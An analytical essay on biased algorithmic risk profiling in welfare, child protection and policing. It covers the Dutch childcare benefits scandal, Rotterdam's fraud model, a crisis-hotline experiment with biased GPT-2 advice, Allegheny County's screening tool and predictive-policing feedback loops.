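These rules harm poor families most. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 on childcare and forget the same signature, and officials label both as fraudsters. The low-income family has received 96% of the cost, so it must repay €7,680 immediately. The high-income family has received a third, so it owes about €2,670 and may pay in instalments.

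The authorities also had a financial motive to be strict, because they had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection. Families lost their homes, jobs and savings. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, but the scandal reached the public only in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The state promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and by May 2026 it had spent more than €9 billion on compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026).

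### Selection by origin

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications for childcare benefits in 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reports that the tax authorities took action far more often against parents of foreign descent than against parents of Dutch descent.

| Action by the tax authorities | Year | Likelihood for parents of foreign descent, relative to Dutch descent |
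|---|---|---|
| Supervisory action of any kind, on average | 2014 and 2018 | Up to 2 times |
| Selection by the risk model for a further check | 2014 | 8 times |
| Record of intent or gross negligence | 2014 | 7 times |
| Record of intent or gross negligence | 2018 | 5 times |

The model's selections were far more skewed than checks overall, so the other kinds of check must have affected the two groups more equally. This is evidence against the idea that the model merely reproduced the habits of staff.

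These ratios compare selection rates and do not show how many parents in each group the model wrongly flagged. A model that selects only the highest scores can turn a modest difference in average risk into a large difference in selection rates. If parents of foreign descent made somewhat more mistakes on complicated Dutch forms, some gap would have appeared even without citizenship as an input. The published ratios do not show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

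The Institute could draw a legal conclusion without separating them. It found enough reason to suspect discrimination to shift the burden of proof, so the tax authorities must now show in each case that they did not discriminate against the parents. The Dutch data protection authority had already gone further and found the tax office's approach, including its algorithms, unlawful and discriminatory, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

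### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

The model largely influenced which parents came under suspicion, while laws and officials determined the consequences. If the authorities had used the same biased model but asked for missing signatures, parents without Dutch citizenship would have faced more paperwork, which is unfair but rarely ruinous. Choosing parents at random would have made the selection fair, but under the same recovery rules families would still have gone bankrupt over small mistakes.

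The two kinds of harm also reinforced each other. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) describes how the tax authorities followed a principle officials called "high benefit, high risk". The lowest earners receive the highest benefits, so this principle directed checks at the families who would owe most if an official found an error. Because many of these families belonged to ethnic minorities, a rule about money also affected minorities disproportionately.

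Amnesty International does not attribute the whole scandal to the algorithm, and describes its report as covering a small but underreported part of it. That seems right, though news reports often blame the algorithm alone. People wrote the €3,000 rule, chose to search for Ghanaian applicants and declined to answer parents' letters.

### The call for a halt in 2026

The Dutch government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism in 2022, partly in response to the scandal. On 7 May 2026 the commission called on the government to end its current uses of data-driven profiling and limit any further spread. It said agencies should instead check claims at random or check them all.

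The commission warns that profiling can create feedback loops. Several agencies may also profile the same people, so disadvantages that look small in each system add up. Citizens often don't know that an agency has profiled them, which makes it hard to object. The commission also found that agencies frequently have no evidence that profiling works better than random checks.

If the government continues anyway, the commission wants it to prove in advance that a system has no direct or indirect discriminatory effect, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The commission does support collecting personal data on inequality with people's consent, and an agency would need those data for such a test.

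The commission's argument rests mainly on principles of good government and on known scandals, so it does not establish that every profiling system now in use is biased. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission accepts that a halt would be a major change for agencies, but warns that continuing could bring "high recovery costs". That warning is persuasive, given that the childcare scandal has already cost billions.

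Others disagree about whether profiling can be made acceptable. Amnesty International wants a legal ban on risk profiling by governments and says agencies should stop at once (van Trigt, 2026). *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory and that benefit fraud is not a reliable target for prediction. By contrast, TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a guideline, published in June 2026, meant to help public bodies judge whether a profiling algorithm is fair. The draft required an independent audit before an agency used a model. The commission welcomed the high standards but doubted that existing practice could meet them.

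### The government's response

The government has neither accepted nor rejected the call for a halt. The commission repeated its advice in its final report, published on 8 June. In a letter of 2 July, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Racisme en Discriminatie* (2026), the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, wrote that the cabinet would respond to that report and the profiling report together, but gave no date. The ministry's next progress letter, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026), dated 14 October, still discussed the planning of the response.

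Heerma also declined to make the commission's discrimination test compulsory, although parliament had asked for this. In the test, a public body examines its own procedures over four group sessions. About 40 bodies had used it in the six months to May 2026. Heerma argued that the test was too new and that requiring it could weaken its effect. Heerma instead promised €4.3 million to encourage its use until 2030.

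A planned change in the law may matter more. At present, people generally cannot complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about discrimination in government decisions. Race discrimination in social security is an exception, so the Institute could handle dozens of complaints about childcare benefits. The ministry is preparing to extend the equal treatment law to government action, and expects to publish a draft for consultation in the first half of 2027.

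Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports that the data protection authority will in exceptional cases let the tax office use sensitive personal data to check for discrimination.

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. It disproportionately flagged students with a migration background. The government apologised and in 2024 set aside €61 million to repay them. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that DUO is building a new system and that the education minister has promised an independent check before it starts.

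The second agency, the UWV, pays unemployment and disability benefits. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that an internal analysis found the UWV's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had known of the analysis since the previous December. Fines come at the end of an investigation, so selecting claims more fairly would not necessarily remove such a gap.

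### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank roughly 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and investigated those with the highest scores. Most Dutch cities refuse to share their fraud models, but Rotterdam gave its model to journalists at Lighthouse Reports and accidentally included the training data. This let them rebuild the model and publish their findings in 2023.

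The consulting firm Accenture helped develop the model, which used 315 pieces of information about each person. The journalists found that some were ordinary facts, such as age, sex and marital status, according to Global Voices' *Undertones*. Others were intrusive, such as the length of a person's last relationship, or seemingly irrelevant, such as whether they played sport. The model also used language skills and caseworkers' impressions, including how well a person could convince and influence others.

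These inputs fed 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about a person that leads to a number, and the model combines the 500 numbers into one score. The same answer can therefore affect different people's scores differently. In an invented tree, the first question might be whether a claimant speaks Dutch well. If she does, the tree adds nothing to her score. If she doesn't, the next question is whether she has children, and the tree adds 0.02 only if she does. Poor Dutch therefore raises a mother's score but not a childless woman's.

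The journalists had a working copy of the model, so they could run counterfactual audits on made-up claimants. Scores tended to rise for claimants who were women, were in their twenties or thirties, had children, spoke languages other than Dutch, or seemed shy to a caseworker. As a hypothetical example, say the threshold for investigation is 0.60 and a woman scores 0.58. If a caseworker's note that she seems shy adds 0.03, she faces an investigation.

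This is good evidence that the model treated people differently according to characteristics associated with migration. It doesn't show how many of those people were wrongly flagged, because that depends on whether their claims were correct. The training data couldn't show this either, because they came from past investigations and so had the problem of selective labels.

Rotterdam's model used language as an input, and the city used the resulting scores to decide whom to investigate. Even if people who read little Dutch make more mistakes on Dutch forms, that would be a reason to help them with the forms rather than investigate them. Experts whom Lighthouse Reports consulted said the model was only marginally better than choosing people at random.

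### France and Sweden

Since about 2010, France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has scored the households it pays. Campaigners obtained the source code of older versions of its model and published an analysis in 2023. They calculated scores for typical households and found that having a low income, being unemployed, receiving minimum income support and living in a poor district raised the score.

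They measured how the code responded to poverty and insecurity. The claim that it disadvantages ethnic minorities is an inference from the fact that minorities are more often poor. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with the agency's data, and French agencies rarely record ethnicity. The CNAF replied that staff make the final decision and that the model is used to find payment errors, which are more common among people whose benefits depend on incomes that change often. This may well explain the scores, but poor households still bear the burden of more checks because the rules for their benefits are more complicated.

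In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the use of the model. One of them, La Quadrature du Net (2026), began a separate case in November 2026 against checks that the police request. It says the police request several thousand a year, need not give a reason, and particularly target young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor districts, but it gives no figures by ethnicity to support this. Still, the practice is a reminder that an agency may choose people unfairly even without a model.

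The Swedish Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning in 2013 to select claims to investigate for a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on people the agency had investigated in 2017, some chosen with the model and others at random. The random sample made it possible to estimate how often each demographic group's claims were incorrect, which the Dutch selection ratios could not show.

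The journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people with a foreign background, women, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Sweden's inspectorate for social insurance had already concluded in 2018 that the profiling did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the criticism, saying that the system complied with Swedish law, that anyone entitled to the benefit would still receive it, and that publishing details would help people avoid detection. Even if they still receive the benefit, parents who have done nothing wrong bear the burden of an investigation and may be waiting for the money. According to reports in November 2025, the agency stopped using the model after the Swedish data protection authority intervened.

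### What courts have ruled

Courts have struck down automated systems for benefit claimants without finding that the systems made more errors about one ethnic group. The Dutch system SyRI combined records from many agencies to find possible fraud, and the government had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could see or check how the system assessed people. The judges recognised a risk of discrimination but could not establish whether any discrimination had occurred, since the government had not disclosed the model.

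A South African system excluded people in poverty, though there is no evidence so far of ethnic bias. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how the grant works. It pays R370 (about $23) a month, little more than half the amount the country's official poverty line allows for food alone. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group.

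Under regulations of April 2022, people could apply for the grant only online. A computer system searched their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases its decision was final. The system used fixed checks instead of a learned risk score, and one check treated any bank deposit as income. If a woman with no earnings borrowed R500 from a cousin to buy food, or received money on behalf of a neighbour, the system could refuse her the grant. People also had to appeal online, so those without internet access had no practical way to correct the mistake.

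The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. The people who lost the grant may not all have been entitled to it, because the regulations changed the eligibility rules as well as the checks. But 5.6 million is less than a third of the government's estimate of the target group.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026.

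Gaffley calls the system discriminatory, but the facts in his article concern people who lack income or internet access. He does not compare how often eligible applicants from different ethnic groups were refused. The case therefore supports a claim of wrongful exclusion, but showing algorithmic bias against an ethnic group would require evidence that the bank checks rejected its eligible members more often than other eligible applicants. The checks could have had this effect if, for example, some communities lend money between relatives more than others do.

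### Do scores aim checks better than the alternatives?

The main argument for scoring claimants is that an agency can't check everyone. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government said that risk profiles make checks better targeted and more efficient, which is necessary because inspectors are scarce. It said profiles can also help claimants by preventing incorrect applications. If a model works, an agency can find as many incorrect claims while checking fewer honest people.

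To estimate how large this benefit might be and who would receive it, suppose an agency pays two groups of equal size, A and B, and 10% of the claims in each are incorrect. The agency wants to find 100 incorrect claims. If it checks claims at random, 10% of its checks will find an incorrect one. If it uses a model, 15% will, but 80% of the people the model selects will belong to group B.

| | Random checks | Model |
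|---|---|---|
| Checks needed to find 100 incorrect claims | 1,000 | 667 |
| People with correct claims who are checked | 900 | 567 |
| Of these, in group A | 450 | 113 |
| Of these, in group B | 450 | 453 |

The model spares 333 people with correct claims from investigation, and in effect all of them belong to group A. People in group B with correct claims are no better off than under random checks. An agency that reports only its overall success rate would present this as an improvement for everyone.

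There is little published evidence on how much better models perform than random selection. Rotterdam's model barely improved on chance. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has reported that a model for screening advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, was about three times as effective as random selection, which is a substantial gain if correct. But the department's own analysis in 2024 found statistically significant differences in how the model treated some groups, and the press reported that nationality was among the characteristics involved.

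Ghebreab says in the UvA interview that research shows random sampling to be at least as effective as profiling, but gives no figures. The general claim is doubtful, since a model that finds any real pattern should outperform chance. It is more plausible if effectiveness takes into account the harm done by wrongful suspicion and lost trust, as Ghebreab thinks it should. Random checks also supply the unbiased data that auditors need.

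Many agencies would replace a model with staff judgement, or with tips from neighbours and the police, rather than with random checks. The Dutch officials who investigated every Ghanaian applicant did so without needing a risk score. A fair trial of a model would therefore compare it with both random checks and the agency's usual methods, and count the honest people investigated in each group. Amsterdam tried something close to this with Smart Check, a model it designed to be fairer than Rotterdam's.

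## Do the people who use a biased recommendation correct it?

Agencies often defend a risk score by saying that a person makes the final decision, as France's family benefits agency did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that this oversight must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Oversight can do this only if reviewers recognise a biased recommendation and override it. People followed biased advice in some experiments, but child protection workers often disregarded their scores at work.

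### The crisis hotline experiment

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how people use biased advice when responding to calls to a fictitious crisis line. The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts recruited through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight call summaries online, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake could be serious, since a violent patient may hurt medical staff and a police response may endanger a patient who is not violent.

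For each participant and each summary, the researchers randomly chose whether to describe the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether to identify him as Muslim or not mention religion. The same emergency appeared with different identities, so the emergencies could not explain a consistent difference between groups.

The researchers also divided the participants into five groups. One group received no advice, and the other four received advice from a biased or an unbiased model, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence. The flag appeared only when the model would have recommended calling the police rather than medical help.

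| Group | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 102 | 108 |
| Recommendations from the unbiased model | 87 | 114 |
| Recommendations from the biased model | 90 | 103 |
| Flags from the unbiased model | 80 | 94 |
| Flags from the biased model | 79 | 97 |

Both models were versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The team deliberately biased one by fine-tuning it on only 2,000 short example sentences. That model then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The unbiased model was equally likely to suggest calling the police for every group.

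### What the participants did

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, the odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.54 for African-American men would then mean odds of 0.66, or a probability of about 40%. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

The table compares African-American men with Caucasian men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and a difference is statistically significant if its interval excludes 1.

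| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

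Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. When given biased recommendations, both groups called the police significantly more often for African-American and Muslim men, and clinical training gave little protection. The significant differences disappeared when the biased advice came as flags instead of recommendations.

Flags seem to have worked mainly by reducing the model's influence. When the unbiased model recommended the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.74 times as high as when it recommended medical help. When it flagged a call, their odds were only 1.57 times as high, and non-experts did not respond significantly to its flags. An agency that replaces recommendations with flags to reduce the harm from a biased model may therefore also lose some of the benefit of a good one.

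Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might not notice bias in a model that recommended calling the police at a normal rate overall.

The evidence on wording is also weaker for African-American men than for Muslim men. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the interval for African-American men reaches 1.65, so the disparity could be as large as the one recommendations produced.

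The experiment also does not prove that the unaided participants were unbiased, because the interval for non-experts and African-American men extends to 1.50. The summaries explicitly stated each man's race and revealed religion in phrases such as "as he is a practicing Muslim", which may have made participants guard against prejudice. They might have shown more prejudice if a name, voice or photograph had suggested race or religion instead.

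The cases were invented, and no real person was waiting for help. Because the researchers created the bias on purpose, the experiment shows how people respond to a biased model but not how often real models are biased in this way. The advice was also very short. A current language model could give reasons for its recommendation, but these might not help reviewers, since Adam and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

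### Other evidence on following and overriding advice

*BiasLab* (2026) found a similar pattern in a hiring experiment. People who worked without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, but those given race-biased recommendations chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

People do not always follow advice so closely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. One possible reason is that these participants had made a prediction before seeing the advice, while those in the hotline experiment saw the advice together with the case.

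Overriding advice can also add bias. The same review reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations only 70% of the time. In sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that the defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm, and that Black defendants received longer sentences. Albright found that judges' bail decisions with an algorithm were more racially unequal than either their earlier unaided decisions or the algorithm's recommendations.

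### How caseworkers talk about a score

In January 2026, Wildeman and three co-authors published a study of how child protection workers in Douglas County, Colorado, discuss risk scores. The study used transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of removal from home within two years. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score.

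The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middling ones unhelpful. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score agreed with their view, they accepted it without criticism. When it disagreed, they usually explained why the tool was wrong. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards looking further into the family. Across the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly associated.

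The workers had some good reasons for disagreeing. The model used past records and didn't take the current allegation into account. In one case, a child was injured in a fight with their mother, and a worker pointed out that without the family's earlier record the score would probably have been 1. Workers also knew whether a family was already getting help and which adult the child was actually living with.

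Other objections rested on misunderstandings. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model did not use criminal records. A worker who discounts a high score because they think a criminal record raised it is adjusting for a factor the model did not use. Training lasted three hours, and some workers admitted that they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant.

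This evidence is more direct than interviews because it records actual discussions. But it comes from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. The study also did not compare decisions by race. It shows that staff can resist a score, which would limit the harm from a biased tool, but it does not show that they resist more often when the score is biased.

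### Did screeners in Allegheny County reduce the racial gap?

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which helps call screeners decide which families to investigate. They calculated that if the county had let the tool decide alone between August 2016 and May 2018, investigating whenever a child scored 15 or more out of 20, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9 points.

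In April 2022, the county told the researchers that it used different records for its own analysis, and gave them those records. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the new records in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share of children investigated, new data | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
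| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held in the new data, but another reversed. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, while in the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. In the new data, the gap also barely changed after the tool was introduced, whereas in the original data it had appeared to fall from 11.3 points to 9.

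The choice of threshold also matters. In the new data, investigating every child who scored 15 or more would have meant many more investigations than the screeners ordered. But a higher threshold would not have closed the gap between Black and white children. The highest scores, which triggered an instruction to investigate, went to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

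It is less clear that screeners were correcting a racial bias. The original figures imply that they investigated about 69% of Black children and 65% of white children with scores of 15 or more, and about 45% and 40% of those with lower scores. They were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same broad recommendation, perhaps because Black children had higher scores within each band. The racial gap narrowed because screeners often disagreed with the tool in both directions, and even random disagreement would have this effect. If a reviewer followed the tool for half of all families and tossed a coin for the rest, a 20-point gap would shrink to 10.

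Interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors suggest that their disagreement with the tool was not random. Many thought it gave too high a score to families with long histories of contact with public services. One screener wanted to close a case despite its score of 20, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Five said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. The researchers watched one screener handle a report about a white boy who needed nine root canals. The screener said the dentist had not reported the boy because he was white.

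### The developers' reply

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the AFST without people. They argue that the relevant comparison is with screeners who have no tool.

The study covered 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool's introduction, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

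The effect was largest for families whose scores left screeners the least discretion. The county investigates most of these families by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. The tool appears to have added high-risk white families whom screeners would otherwise have missed. The share of reports that screeners closed but that led to a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

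Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county, which they disclose. Their method assumes that nothing else changed the racial gap when the tool arrived. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and later widened, but the reduction among high-risk families lasted. To judge whether a disparity was justified, the team compared children with the same likelihood of later foster care placement, an outcome that may itself be biased.

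The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues found that people using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap was also smaller than when people had worked without the tool. The studies disagree more about how much the tool narrowed the gap, since the new data in the extended analysis show a fall of only 0.7 points. That analysis counted children rather than reports, covered fewer years and made no statistical adjustments.

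Randomised trials give stronger evidence, because chance decides which cases come with a score. For *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Showing supervisors a score increased services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes another trial, with 4,681 participants, in which access to a score reduced racial disparities, especially among low-risk children. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children in contact with child protection where that trial took place were Black.

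A broader study, *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), also suggests that the scores did not cause harm. It found that adopting risk scores in 121 counties reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%, mainly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. None of these results proves that staff spotted biased scores, because the scores may have been unbiased, or less biased than unaided judgement.

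### When can an agency rely on human review?

Reviewers need time to assess a recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, grows with workload, time pressure and inexperience, according to research cited by van der Boor and van der Boor. In that research, it made clinicians 26% more likely to follow incorrect recommendations. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it together, which few emergency dispatchers could do. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that inexperience also matters in child protection, where newer hotline workers' decisions matched risk scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced.

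The way a system presents its output can make it easier or harder for staff to correct a biased recommendation. An agency can show a flag instead of an instruction, and can ask staff to record their own view before they see the output. But the Douglas County workers rarely changed their minds after recording their view, so with this second measure an accurate score would also have little effect.

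Reviewers must also have the authority to disagree with a recommendation. Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode the instruction to investigate for 21% of the children it covered. But discretion also allows reviewers' own bias to affect decisions, as the research on judges shows. An agency should therefore record each override and the reason for it, and compare overrides between groups.

Most importantly, reviewers need information that the model lacks. During the AFST's first year and a half, a technical fault produced some incorrect scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow those scores. They could compare each score with the allegation and the family's records. A nurse who relies on the same faulty oximeter reading as a triage model can't make that kind of comparison, and neither could the Dutch civil servants who received a high fraud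 score without an explanation.

Even well-informed reviewers need to know what a fair result would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* raises the question of whether an overseer must accept the developer's definition of fairness, which the law does not clearly settle. A reviewer who aims for equal selection rates will override different decisions from one who aims for equal error rates.

Finally, reviewers can correct only the cases they see. The US care-management programme, for example, never asked doctors about seriously ill patients whose predicted costs were too low.

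## Do these systems make existing inequality worse?

A biased system may still be fairer than the people whose decisions it replaced, so researchers have to determine whether it reproduces, widens or narrows the existing gap between groups.

In an invented example, a hotline's staff used to investigate 40% of reports about group A and 50% of reports about group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. With a risk score, they investigate 40% and 47%. The gap has narrowed to 7 points, but an auditor who saw only the new figures might blame the score for it. If the new figures were 40% and 55%, the gap would have widened. The comparison also depends on how the gap is measured. If staff now investigated 20% and 25%, the gap would have halved in percentage points, but reports about group B would still be 1.25 times as likely to lead to an investigation.

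To show that a system copies existing inequality, a study has to trace a gap between groups from past decisions into the training data and then into the scores. To show that the system widens or narrows that gap, a study also has to estimate what people would have decided about the same cases without it. The best method is to choose at random which cases come with a score. Comparing decisions before and after a system is introduced is weaker, because other policies may change at the same time. Some well-known studies include no such comparison. For example, Obermeyer's team showed that a care-management algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, but did not show whether doctors would have chosen more or fewer Black patients without it.

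### How a feedback loop preserves or widens a gap

Two districts have equal need, but an agency's records show 60 cases in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because inspectors used to visit A more often. The agency makes 100 inspections a year and finds a new case in one of every ten, in either district. How the records change depends on how the agency divides its inspections between the districts.

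| Recorded cases, A:B | Inspections in proportion to the records | All inspections in the district with more records | Half in each district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| After 1 year | 66:44 | 70:40 | 65:45 |
| After 2 years | 72:48 | 80:40 | 70:50 |
| After 10 years | 120:80 | 160:40 | 110:90 |

If districts A and B have the same rate of cases but A has 60% of the records, sending inspectors in proportion to the records preserves the imbalance. 60 inspections in A find six cases and 40 in B find four, so the split stays at 60:40, and the wrong figure looks more certain as data accumulates. If every inspection goes to the district with more records, A's share of the records rises to 80% in ten years. Dividing the inspections equally corrects the records, but slowly. Dividing the cases found by the number of inspections would give a rate of one in ten for both districts,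 but a model trained only on the number of cases cannot do this.

One analysis of this question comes from research on predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When they assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data, the algorithm's forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the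 places it had already selected.

The Markup (2021) notes that this study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Another objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on police records, and that the argument applies to any records that depend on where police look.

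### The mathematics of the loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to prove how such a loop behaves. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

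When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and on chance, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the final share of red balls averages 60% and lies between 50% and 70% in about 95% of runs.

Even a slight difference in the rates at which patrols find crime leads to a much larger difference in where patrols are sent. If patrols find a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B, B should get 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. Each district's crime record grows in proportion to its current size, like compound interest, so the district with the higher rate accounts for a growing share of recorded crime.

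However, the long-run result may take a very long time to appear. If both districts start with 50 recorded crimes, A's record would have to reach about 50,000 before B's was twice as large. A rule that sends every patrol to the place with the highest forecast does damage much sooner, as the table shows. PredPol's software worked more like that rule, because each day it selected the places with the highest predicted crime rates.

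Reports from the public weaken the loop, since they do not depend on where patrols go. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in the two districts and *w* the weight that residents' reports have in the data. District A's long-run share of patrols, *x*, then solves

(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)*x*² − [(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*) + *w*(*a* + *b*)]*x* + *wa* = 0.

If the crime rate is 10% in district A and 11% in district B, A should get 47.6% of the patrols. It gets 46.4% if reports from residents have half the weight in the data, 37.6% if they have a tenth, and none if the data contain only crimes that patrols discovered. Ambulance services and child protection hotlines rely mostly on calls from the public, so a runaway feedback loop is less likely there. But these figures hold only if residents of both districts report the same share of crimes. If people in one district are afraid to call, the data will undercount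 crime there.

### Loops in live systems

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured one link of the loop in a working police system, in a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, PredPol changed the crimes it used to produce patrol maps there. The software kept producing the old maps without showing them to officers, so Jabri could estimate how patrols affected the places on them. Patrols prevented about three serious crimes for every 1,000 boxes on the maps, while recorded traffic offences appeared to rise. A model trained on burglaries would therefore later send fewer patrols to the same places, while one trained on traffic offences would send more. Patrols also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence, because police arrested fewer white people.

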